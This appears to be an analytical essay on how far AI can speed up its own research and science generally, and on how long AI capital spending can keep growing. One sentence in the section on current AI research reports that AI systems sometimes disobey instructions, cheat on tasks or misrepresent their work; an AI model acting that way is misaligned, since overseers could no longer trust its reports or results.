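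Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about explosive growth, with academics more sceptical than staff at the leading companies. Company staff see more of the evidence but also have more reason to believe in what they are building. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for their own use, which would make an acceleration harder to see from outside.

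### How much of the research AI does now

AI's share of the code that Anthropic approves rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Chan and colleagues also report a broader measure from the company. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI and Google report using AI in almost all their technical work.

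The 26% is more informative than the 80%, because writing code is only part of research and AI can produce a lot of code that achieves little. But even if AI did its part in no time and the other 74% of the work took as long as before, research would be only 35% faster.

AI systems have improved very quickly on tests of research skills. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which AI systems try to reproduce the results of existing research. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached top scores fifteen months later. One automated system generated its own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can be less strict than the main conference.

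AI can also beat human experts at some research tasks. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working on their own have produced better solutions to a problem in AI safety research than experts have, and that in some situations AI predicts more accurately than experts which research ideas will work. An AI system has an advantage wherever a computer can score the results, because it can try many methods and keep the best.

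AI systems also have weaknesses that matter for the feedback loop. Chan and colleagues note that they sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that people have to step in when they can't complete a task. A system that misrepresents its work would judge its own research badly, even with thousands of copies running.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples by taking the low-hanging ones. If the robot can reach 80% of the apples, it saves the pickers a lot of time, but they still need a ladder for the rest, which take the longest to pick. Counting the improvements that AI agents find can therefore overstate their contribution.

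### Time saved and faster progress

People are not very good at judging how much time AI saves them. In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to be careful with surveys that ask staff how much time AI saves them.

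Benchmarks can also overstate how useful AI is. Whitfill and colleagues reported in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject many of the code changes that pass a well-known benchmark's automatic tests, so someone would have to fix or redo that work. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

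Even a real gain in staff productivity speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor. Anthropic has estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observes among its staff. The observed gain was reportedly about fourfold, so the company seems to think about a 40-fold gain would be needed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, with a guess that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough.

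The disagreement is mostly about what limits AI progress. If better software accounts for only half of progress and compute keeps growing at the same rate, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. The productivity gain this requires depends on how much labour matters in software research.

| Software's share of AI progress | Weight on labour | λ | Productivity gain needed to double progress |
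|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1/2 | 1 | 4-fold |
| Half | 1/2 | 1 | 9-fold |
| Half | 1/3 | 1 | 27-fold |
| Half | 1/2 | 0.6 | 39-fold |

These illustrations use the simple formula for combining compute and labour, and the available evidence doesn't rule out any of them. Redwood Research has a point about the last row, though, because a λ of 0.6 reflects duplication among people who work side by side, and researchers who simply work faster don't duplicate one another's work more than before. The 40-fold figure therefore seems too high unless compute is a tight bottleneck. But under most of these assumptions, a fourfold gain would speed up overall progress by well under a factor of two.

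The abilities of new models are rising faster, as we would expect if AI were already speeding up its own development a lot, but the main acceleration probably came too early for that to be the cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration in its index to April 2024, before coding agents did much of the work at AI companies. The rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning is a more likely cause.

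A later jump looked more suggestive of faster progress. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses Anthropic's version of the index, on which Claude Mythos Preview scored about 8 points more in April 2026 than Claude Opus 4.6 had two months earlier. Anthropic calculated that the trend rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year if the break came at Opus 4.6, but only from 15.5 to 28.8 if it came one model earlier, at Opus 4.5. The estimate mostly reflects a single unusually good model, since it changes so much with the choice of starting point.

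Later results support that reading. If scores had kept rising by 67 points a year from Mythos Preview's 161, the best model would have scored about 190 by mid-September. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index that month, exactly on the older trend of 14 points a year. The comparison is rough because Anthropic and Epoch AI calculate their scores separately, but a gap of about 24 points is too large for that to explain.

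*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the most direct estimate of how strong the feedback is. It concludes that progress could keep accelerating without more people or compute if each extra point on Epoch AI's index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over 16 points, gains of 9% per point compound to about four times the original productivity, and gains of 15% to more than nine times.

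The 9% is a rough estimate and depends on the kind of self-reports that METR's trial found unreliable. If engineers reported a fourfold gain when the true gain was twofold, the figure would be 4.4% per point. But the gain per point has been rising recently, so an average since the first coding agents probably understates what the newest models add.

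## AI in the rest of the world's research

AI research probably takes less than a tenth of the world's research money. Some forecasters expect AI to multiply the output of other research too. So far, scientists report that AI saves them about seven hours a week, mostly on computer work, and that experiments increasingly delay their work. Research could speed up much more if AI comes to do most of the thinking. How much more would depend on how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of laboratories, trials and equipment, which nobody has measured well.

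### A century of progress in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that once AI can do nearly all the thinking that human researchers do, it will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. At that pace, the first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

Their argument starts from two growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while AI research effort, which they measure as the number of human researchers needed to make the same contribution, grows at least 25-fold a year. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, and the stock of chips available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. Multiplying these two trends gives the 25-fold figure.

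MacAskill and Moorhouse say AI effort is growing 600 times as fast as human effort, because they divide annual growth of 2,400% by annual growth of 4%. Comparing doubling times is fairer. Human effort doubles in about 18 years and AI effort in under three months, so AI effort is growing about 80 times as fast. The tenfold fall in running costs may also be an overestimate. With the threefold fall that *The Price of Progress* attributes to better algorithms, AI effort would grow 7.5-fold a year.

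AI's growth rate hardly matters while its contribution to research is tiny. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore measure growth from the point when AI research effort matches that of all human researchers, which they think will probably happen within two decades. In their cautious scenario, power shortages then stop training runs from growing and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, but total research effort still grows fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold in a decade. In their aggressive scenario, it grows 25-fold a year.

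MacAskill and Moorhouse convert research effort into progress using the idea production function with a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4, which makes the returns parameter, r, about 0.31. Research effort that grows by 4% a year then improves technology by 1.25% a year, or about 3.5-fold in a century. They calculate that fitting that century of progress into ten years would take at least a 600-fold rise in effort, assuming a big jump at the start. If effort grew at a steady rate instead, the same equation would require a rise of about 2,800-fold. In the cautious scenario, effort rises by much more than either figure, which yields roughly three centuries of progress in ten years.

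The main weakness of the argument is how far MacAskill and Moorhouse extrapolate the equation. Its values come from a period in which research effort rose about 20-fold, but they apply those values to a ten-million-fold rise. In a footnote, they discuss an alternative, which they credit to Phil Trammell, in which extra researchers have fewer and fewer tasks they can do in parallel. The speed of progress then rises with the logarithm of effort, so ten million times the effort makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even if ideas get no harder to find. If effort climbed steadily to that level over the decade, the average speed-up would be about sevenfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their case is no longer clear on this assumption.

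### Research or ordinary work

In March 2025, Erdil and Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that most of AI's economic effect will come from outside research. They accept that an AI system that fully automated research and did nothing else would add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth. But they think the same system would be worth more doing ordinary jobs.

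Erdil and Barnett's evidence is a breakdown of past growth. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, and total factor productivity contributed 0.8 percentage points of that. They credit company-funded research with 0.2 points, based on official estimates. They credit public research with another 0.2, based on Fieldhouse and Mertens's finding that it accounts for a quarter of total factor productivity growth. Research therefore explains 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or about a fifth. Growth in capital per worker explains about half.

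An extra 1% of labour raises American output by about 0.6%, which they estimate is around five times the effect of an extra 1% of research. Even if research caused all growth in total factor productivity, as Bloom and colleagues assume, an extra 1% of research would raise output by only about 0.3%.

This accounting probably understates research's contribution to growth. Companies buy much of their new equipment because someone invented something worth buying. In a standard growth model where capital earns 40% of income, a 1% rise in productivity eventually raises output by 1.67%, because it also makes more investment worthwhile. On that basis, research caused about 0.67 percentage points of growth a year, or 35% of the total. The breakdown also omits research in other countries, although American companies use German and Japanese ideas.

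Comparing percentages also leaves out how much AI each percentage point requires. Erdil and Barnett note that the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. AI workers equal to 1% of the whole workforce would therefore add 20% to the research workforce if they all did research. They would raise output by about 0.6% in ordinary jobs, whereas in research they would eventually raise the level of technology by 1.5% to 4%, if labour makes up 70% of research input. While AI labour is scarce, research looks like the better use of it for society, though the benefit takes decades to arrive.

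The comparison changes once AI labour is abundant. Ten times as much labour across the economy would raise output about fourfold, even before anyone built more factories, while ten times as much research would eventually double the level of technology, at an elasticity of 0.3. Erdil and Barnett also point out that a company that does research collects only part of the benefit, so AI developers can earn more by selling systems that do office work. They may well be right about the source of revenue, even if research turns out to have the larger long-run effect.

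They also predict that AI will take over many ordinary jobs before it can do a scientist's whole job. They went through 14 tasks of medical scientists in an American occupational survey and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of them, including only one of the five most important. The top task is following safety procedures when handling toxic materials.

The prediction still looks reasonable for medicine, but the opposite has happened in mathematics, where AI is solving well-known open problems while people still do most ordinary jobs. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports that scientists use AI more than people in most other occupations do, but using AI is very different from having it do the whole job.

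### Free thinking and slow experiments

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, explains why automating most of a process may speed it up less than people expect. If every step is essential, the steps that are hardest to improve limit the speed of the whole process.

Suppose a research project takes four years, with two years of thinking and two years of experiments. If AI does the thinking instantly and for free, the project takes two years. It goes twice as fast, and no further improvement in AI's thinking can make it go any faster. In general:

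speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

Here s is the share of the time that goes on thinking, and k is how many times faster AI makes the thinking.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking twice as fast | Thinking 10 times as fast | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |

The formula treats thinking and experiments as separate, but MacAskill and Moorhouse object that they aren't. If thinking were almost free, it would be worth doing the equivalent of millions of years of human research to design the most useful experiments and learn more from the results. If better planning halved the number of experiments in the four-year project, it would take one year instead of two. Simulations and old data could replace some other experiments. The objection is fair, but it doesn't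 apply everywhere, since a trial needs at least five years to show that a drug keeps patients alive for five years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also reply that the average matters, so medicine could stand still while other fields advanced quickly. Software companies do about a quarter of the research at the 2,000 companies that spend the most on it. If all the other research continued at its usual speed, software research would have to go 37 times as fast to raise the average to ten times the usual speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that averages like this don't translate directly into growth for the whole economy, because a sector whose products become very cheap can shrink. Farming, for example, produces less than 1% of American GDP after a century of huge gains in productivity.

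Their adjustment for equipment and physical work weights thinking at 70% and physical inputs at 30%. If physical inputs didn't grow, thinking would have to grow about 80,000-fold at a steady rate to produce a century of progress in a decade, which is still far below ten million. But their formula has an elasticity of substitution of 1, so enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment.

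Lower elasticities impose a ceiling. The table keeps their other numbers, holds physical inputs fixed and assumes unlimited AI thinking from the first day.

| Elasticity of substitution | Largest possible rise in research input | Years of ordinary progress in one decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No limit | No limit |
| 0.83 | 412 times | 112 |
| 0.7 | 17 times | 41 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 times | 18 |

Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If research resembles manufacturing in this respect, unlimited AI thinking could fit at most four decades of progress into one. Nobody has a good estimate for research as a whole, but the claim that AI could bring a century of progress in a decade seems to require an elasticity above about 0.8 or a rapid expansion of laboratories.

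MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such an expansion, with robots doing the physical work. They calculate that a 100,000-dollar robot working nearly around the clock could replace 250,000 dollars' worth of labour a year and pay for itself within six months. This assumes the robot can do a skilled worker's job, but they compare the dexterity of general-purpose robots in 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person.

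AI could also speed up growth without replacing researchers. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson found that research using deep learning, the method behind modern AI, relies more on computing equipment than traditional research does. Codreanu and colleagues cite this work for the idea that growth could rise simply because scientists use more of this equipment.

A country can add computers faster than it can add scientists. Suppose research equipment grows by 5% a year and the number of researchers by 1%. If equipment's weight in research rises from 30% to 60%, the growth of research input rises from 2.2% to 3.4% a year. If technology grows one third as fast as research input (an r of one third), its growth rises from 0.7% to 1.1% a year. That would be a valuable and lasting improvement, but far smaller than the one MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

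### Mathematics and medicine

Mathematics is close to ideal for AI because a project consists almost entirely of thinking. Retraction Watch reported that in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

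The model therefore made no progress on about nine in ten problems, but this hardly mattered, because a failed proof uses some computing time and a computer can check a proof written in a suitable formal language. OpenAI also withdrew three of the papers a day later over a sign error. A mistake like that in a clinical result would have taken far longer to find. If each of the 4,000 attempts had needed a million-dollar experiment, the exercise would have cost 4 billion dollars.

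Zitnik (2026) makes the same comparison in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. In mathematics and in the search for better programs, AI can generate a huge number of candidates and score each one at negligible cost. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and the result may only partly answer the question. AI systems also have less to learn from, because results are few and noisy and arrive long after the decisions that led to them.

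Protein research has already been through one large speed-up of this kind. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, far more than laboratory methods could realistically have determined. But researchers who know a protein's shape still have to find out what it does in a living cell and whether a drug that binds to it will help a patient. In the Scientific American article *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall finds no speed-up in drug discovery or experimental biology comparable to the one in mathematics.

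Automated laboratories could narrow the gap, but they're expensive and still limited. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that most of the experiments that machines can run on their own are in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Larger experiments also need larger simulations, and the data to train those simulations are scarce.

### What scientists have gained so far

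Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Nearly half used AI every day.

Saving seven hours in a 45-hour week is like getting 18% more working time. If research input everywhere rose by 18% and stayed there, an r of one third implies that technology would eventually be about 6% higher. The American economy gets roughly that much from six years of new ideas. The gain would be large compared with the cost of the software subscriptions, but it would happen only once unless AI saved more time each year.

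The true time saving may well be smaller. Programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI sped them up when it slowed them down, and scientists may be no better at judging their own time. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. The team also recruited its scientists through online panels, where frequent AI users may be overrepresented.

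About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages such as experiments and data collection. We would expect this from the argument of Aghion, Jones and Jones if AI speeds up only the early steps. But cuts in government research budgets could have the same effect, because a laboratory that can't afford to run its experiments will also build up a backlog.

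A bigger backlog can help, since a scientist with forty untested ideas can choose better than one with four, but only if scientists or their AI tools can tell which ideas are good. Codreanu and colleagues also report a tilt towards safer questions, which suggests that some of the extra choice is wasted.

Records of what scientists do with AI fit the survey. For Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), Hermle, Jones, Althoff and colleagues classified about 207,000 research sessions with Claude. According to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), scientists mostly used Claude for analysing data and writing. They used it much less for generating ideas and collecting data, which the researchers in an accompanying survey considered the most important parts of their work. They hardly used it for the tasks that AI is least able to do, including most physical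 work.

Hermle and colleagues also modelled how much AI could raise research output. In statistics and computer science, current AI abilities could roughly double it, and automating everything except physical work could raise it 15- to 16-fold. They present these numbers as scenarios, not forecasts. Under the simple speed-up formula, a 16-fold gain means people still do only about 6% of the work at the old pace. So small a share is believable in statistics but not in a field that depends on growing cells or running trials.

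*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found a similar pattern in more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages, and scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, for example to have something checked or revised. In an accompanying survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. They had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so their optimism is weak evidence that it will.

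All three studies come from companies that sell AI, and none measured discoveries. A better test would randomly assign laboratories to work with or without AI tools, then count the results from each group that other laboratories could reproduce a few years later.

### Whether AI takes from other fields

AI could slow other research by drawing away its money and people. A statistician who joins an AI company may be leaving a team of epidemiologists. Scientists who need chips to model the climate or proteins must compete with AI developers for them, and pay more when chips are scarce. If AI companies push up the pay of programmers and mathematicians, every other research group that employs them can do a little less with the same budget.

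World spending doesn't suggest that the AI boom has caused an outright decline in other research. If WIPO's forecast for 2026 is right and prices rise by 3%, world research spending will grow by about 270 billion dollars. The low estimate of AI research spending rises by about 43 billion that year, and the high estimate by about 126 billion. Research outside AI would still grow by about 1% to 3% after inflation. This calculation is rough because it relies on assumed growth rates for AI, and it doesn't show how fast other research would have grown without the AI boom.

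The American figures look worse. Businesses spent about 655 billion dollars on research outside AI in 2022 and 657 billion in 2023, so this spending fell after inflation, while spending on AI research grew by 76%. But the 2023 change in reporting practices and the probable relabelling of software projects as AI would both make other research appear to stagnate, even if no one had moved from it into AI.

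Differences between industries are just as hard to interpret. Research spending is rising fast at large software companies and falling at car and aerospace companies, but a car company with falling sales might have cut its research anyway. Much of AI developers' funding also comes from investors who would otherwise have bought other technology shares, so that money would not have gone to cancer research.

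Crowding out is more plausible in public research, where the total budget is set in advance and has been falling. Hall notes that the American government has made AI a research priority. When a budget shrinks, any increase for AI has to come from other fields. Governments mostly don't publish what they spend on AI across all fields, so the size of any shift is unknown. Counts of new doctoral students by field, and records of where researchers move and what they earn, would be better evidence of a shift than spending totals.

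There is some evidence that AI changes what scientists choose to study. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences relied on AI methods. According to Physics World, scientists who used AI had more impact and advanced faster in their careers, but collectively their work covered an almost 5% narrower range of topics. Brown (2026), in *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*, describes the worry that fewer questions will attract attention, funding and talent as a result.

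One likely reason for the narrowing is that machine learning works best where a lot of data already exist, so scientists who use it gather in the same well-studied areas. The career advantage may exist partly because ambitious scientists at rich universities probably adopt AI first. The papers go back to 1980, and most predate chatbots, which help with a much wider range of topics than earlier AI tools did. A narrowing of 5% is small compared with the time savings that scientists report, but it would matter more if the neglected topics were the ones where new fields begin.

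## How long AI spending can keep growing

AI capital expenditure is approaching $1 trillion a year. It can't keep growing by 70% a year for much more than three or four years unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. The largest technology companies plan another big increase for 2027, but some of them already spend more cash than they take in, and AI-linked shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. A slowdown in spending would not stop AI progress, though it could delay some milestones by years.

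### Why growth matters more than the level

In the idea production function, the long-run pace of progress depends on how fast research input grows. For example, suppose a developer's compute has been growing fourfold a year. If the developer doubles its budget once and then returns to fourfold growth, it moves half a year ahead of its old path and stays there.

If the developer's compute doubles each year instead of quadrupling, it has half as much as planned after one year and a thirty-second as much after five. By then the developer is two and a half years behind schedule, and it falls another six months behind every year. Progress can therefore slow even while spending sets new records, if spending is growing more slowly than before.

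### A trillion dollars growing at 70% a year

The table starts from capital expenditure of $1 trillion, rounds its share of gross world product up to 1%, and assumes world product grows by 5% a year, including inflation.

| Years from the start | AI capital expenditure (trillion dollars) | Share of gross world product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.9 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 4.9 | 4.2% |
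| 4 | 8.4 | 6.9% |
| 5 | 14.2 | 11.1% |

In the seventh year, AI spending would exceed a quarter of world GDP, about the share that now goes to all investment, including houses, roads and factories.

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4% of American output in their most expensive year. British railway building peaked at roughly 7% of national output in 1847, then fell by more than half within three years. The railways are the better comparison for AI spending because private investors paid for them in the hope of a profit.

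These are shares of one country's output, so they aren't directly comparable with a share of world product. Epoch AI puts a trillion dollars of AI capital expenditure at 3% of American output, although companies build some of the data centres abroad. By that measure, AI spending is already far above Apollo's share and a little under half of the railway peak. Three more years of 70% growth would raise it to nearly 13%, well above the railway peak.

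Investors and analysts don't expect that. A chart from the investment company Vanguard, *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, combines past spending by the largest cloud and internet companies (hyperscalers) with analysts' average forecasts.

| Year | Hyperscalers' capital expenditure (billion dollars) | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 241 | 56% |
| 2025 | 416 | 73% |
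| 2026 | 777 | 87% |
| 2027 | about 1,100 | 42% |
| 2028 | about 1,200 | 9% |
| 2029 | about 1,100 | −8% |
| 2030 | about 1,200 | 9% |

Dell'Oro Group, a market research firm, also expects slow growth. It forecasts that spending on all data centres worldwide will rise from nearly 1 trillion dollars in 2026 to 1.7 trillion in 2030, or about 14% a year, according to Fibre Systems.

Such forecasts have been much too low so far. In January, analysts expected about 485 billion dollars of AI capital expenditure for 2026, and by July they expected about 730 billion, according to The Next Web (2026). Forecasts several years ahead also tend to level off because few analysts publish detailed ones, so the flat line after 2027 is weak evidence that spending will stop growing.

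The companies still plan to spend more. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the accounts of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Together they spent over 210 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend 720 to 740 billion over the whole year, up from the roughly 640 billion they planned in January. They gave no totals for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably reach a trillion dollars in 2027, about 37% more than in 2026.

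### The leaders' share of the world's compute

Compute growth at the leading AI developers could slow even if world spending kept growing at 70%. In May 2026, Epoch AI pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had been growing their compute faster than the industry by taking a larger share of it. They can't do that indefinitely, because their share can't exceed 100%.

In Epoch AI's illustration, the two companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their share therefore grows by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and passing 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only slightly faster than the world's.

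The date when the leading developers would hold 80% of the world's compute depends on the growth rates and on which companies count as leaders. More recent data from Epoch AI show that the world's compute capacity grew only 2.6-fold in a year. If it kept growing at that rate, two companies that quadrupled their compute every year would reach 80% in a little over three years. The five leading developers together had about 38% at the end of 2025. If all five quadrupled their compute every year, they would reach 80% less than two years later.

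Once the leading companies have no more compute to absorb from others, quadrupling their compute each year would require spending to roughly triple annually, because chips provide about 30% more compute per dollar each year. Spending would rise from 1 trillion dollars in 2027 to 9 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI concludes that growth like this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

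Epoch AI calls the example naive and its compute estimates tentative. Two or three years of data are too few to establish stable trends. The leaders may also run into difficulty earlier, because other companies have already reserved much of the world's capacity under long contracts and would charge a high price for it. Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop suddenly in 2029, since developers can keep adding chips even with a flat budget and can train new models on the chips they already have.

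The arithmetic seems sound, and newer data put the limit closer. The argument's weakest part is the assumption that the leaders will want to keep quadrupling their compute until they reach the limit. If they can't pay for that, their growth will slow earlier.

### Where the money comes from

Until recently, the largest technology companies paid for most of their data centres with cash from their existing businesses. Epoch AI compared that cash with capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from 2023 to early 2026. Cash from operations grew by about 23% a year and capital expenditure by about 70%. At those rates, capital expenditure would overtake cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. Using a different starting date or adjusting for seasonality shifts that estimate by a quarter or two.

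The forecast was roughly right. Free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter. Fitzgerald puts the combined free cash flow of those three and Microsoft at $62 billion over the latest twelve months, down 70% from a year earlier.

These companies are still profitable after depreciation, but they need other sources of cash to keep raising their spending. FactSet (2026) describes a shift towards borrowing, share sales and large leases. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon sold bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

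AI developers have much smaller businesses to draw on, so they depend more on other people's money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly 50 billion dollars of debt behind data centres for Anthropic, which had annualised revenue of less than 9 billion when it announced the project in November 2025. About 35 billion of this pays for Google's TPU chips, in the following steps:

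1. Anthropic promises to lease the chips for five years.
2. A company set up for the purpose borrows from investment funds and banks, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic.
3. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips. Broadcom, which supplies them, covers most of any remaining loss on 30 billion dollars of the debt.

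Lenders charged 5.75% on most of the debt that Broadcom backs and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't. The rates differ partly because the lenders without that backing are repaid last. Google gives similar support to the loans for the buildings.

Epoch AI concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to limit compute growth in the near term. Broadcom and two investment firms describe the chip deal as the first in a series that could support more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2028. At the same price per gigawatt, the chips alone would require nearly 700 billion dollars of debt.

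The guarantees protect lenders well against trouble at a single developer but less well against an industry-wide slump. Broadcom and Google are normally safer borrowers than Anthropic, but both would lose business in such a slump, when Anthropic would also be most likely to miss its payments. Epoch AI published its analysis in August, before the worst of the fall in share prices.

Companies that rent out AI chips already complain about a shortage of money. Introducing a panel of executives from three of them, The Information said that capital, rather than compute, was becoming the main bottleneck. It cited Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, and a projection by the consultancy McKinsey that demand will reach 156 gigawatts by 2030. Meeting that demand could cost about $7 trillion.

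### The case that revenue will pay for it

One reason to expect AI spending to keep growing is the rising revenue of the leading developers. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at 6.5 billion dollars at the start of 2025, 30 billion at the start of 2026 and 105 billion by August. They know of hardly any company with more than a billion dollars of revenue that has grown even half as fast. If better models keep bringing in money at this rate, developers can spend it on the compute for still better models.

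Google says that about 65% of its latest technical investment went on servers and network equipment, which it expects to last about six years, and 35% on data centres, which last longer. If a trillion dollars were split the same way and the data centres lasted 20 years, depreciation would be roughly 126 billion dollars a year. Generative AI earns nearly 200 billion a year, according to an estimate cited by You and Bye. Depreciation on one year's purchases would therefore equal almost two thirds of that revenue, before the cost of electricity, staff and interest.

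If spending then grew at 70% for three more years, depreciation on the four years' purchases would be about 1.3 trillion dollars a year. To cover it, revenue would need to grow almost sevenfold in three years, or nearly double every year, which is well below the recent growth rate. Companies also use some of the hardware to earn money in other ways, such as choosing which advertisements to show. But the chips may lose their value in less than six years if newer ones are much better.

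So the optimistic case requires revenue to roughly double, rather than keep tripling, at a size where companies normally grow by 20% or 30%. You and Bye themselves give reasons for doubt. The surge of 2026 may come mainly from coding agents, as an earlier one came from ChatGPT, and could fade once most programmers have them. Growth may already have slowed during the year, since the two companies' revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again.

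Threefold growth can't last long in any case. At that rate, the revenue of the leading developers would equal today's world economy in about six years, according to You and Bye. Either growth slows before then or AI transforms the economy.

In early December, news reports suggested that growth had slowed at OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company was behind its internal fourth-quarter revenue targets (summarised in Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide*, 2026). The Guardian reported that it had struggled to increase its sales since September (quoted in Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off*, 2026). This could mean that demand for AI is weakening, or only that customers are moving to Anthropic, which had already overtaken OpenAI. The two companies' combined revenue at the end of 2026 would be much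 better evidence of demand.

### The fall in AI shares

Investors became more doubtful in the autumn. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost almost 13% of its value in one day at the end of October, its worst day ever, after missing analysts' forecasts. Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled in the third quarter, but *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) links the fall partly to slower growth in Google's search business. Amazon's shares dropped by about 7% the same evening.

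On 5 November the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 4.4%, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). Voters in the midterm elections had just backed limits on data centres. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that investors also worried about financing, construction delays and the returns on AI spending. Nvidia lost 9% during the day and its competitor AMD lost 15%. The cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, rose to a record.

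The slide continued for weeks. The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell more than 4% on 25 November, according to The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026). On 4 December, Nvidia's shares fell nearly 8% after the reports about OpenAI's revenue and another that Nvidia might file its quarterly accounts late.

Falling share prices affect some buyers of compute much more than others. Alphabet was still worth over 3 trillion dollars after its worst day, so another 85-billion-dollar share sale would increase its share count by less than 3%. A developer that loses money has to sell shares or borrow to pay its bills, and a chip rental company has to refinance its debts at whatever rate lenders demand. A long slump would probably slow these companies first and leave more of the world's compute with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

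The four companies announced their latest plans before most of the fall, so the plans don't show how they will respond. The companies couldn't cut spending quickly. At the end of September, Google had committed 924 billion dollars to future purchases and another 152 billion to other obligations, including leases that had yet to begin. Agreements like these make a sudden drop in 2027 unlikely, but they are weak evidence about spending in 2029.

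### Power, memory and permission to build

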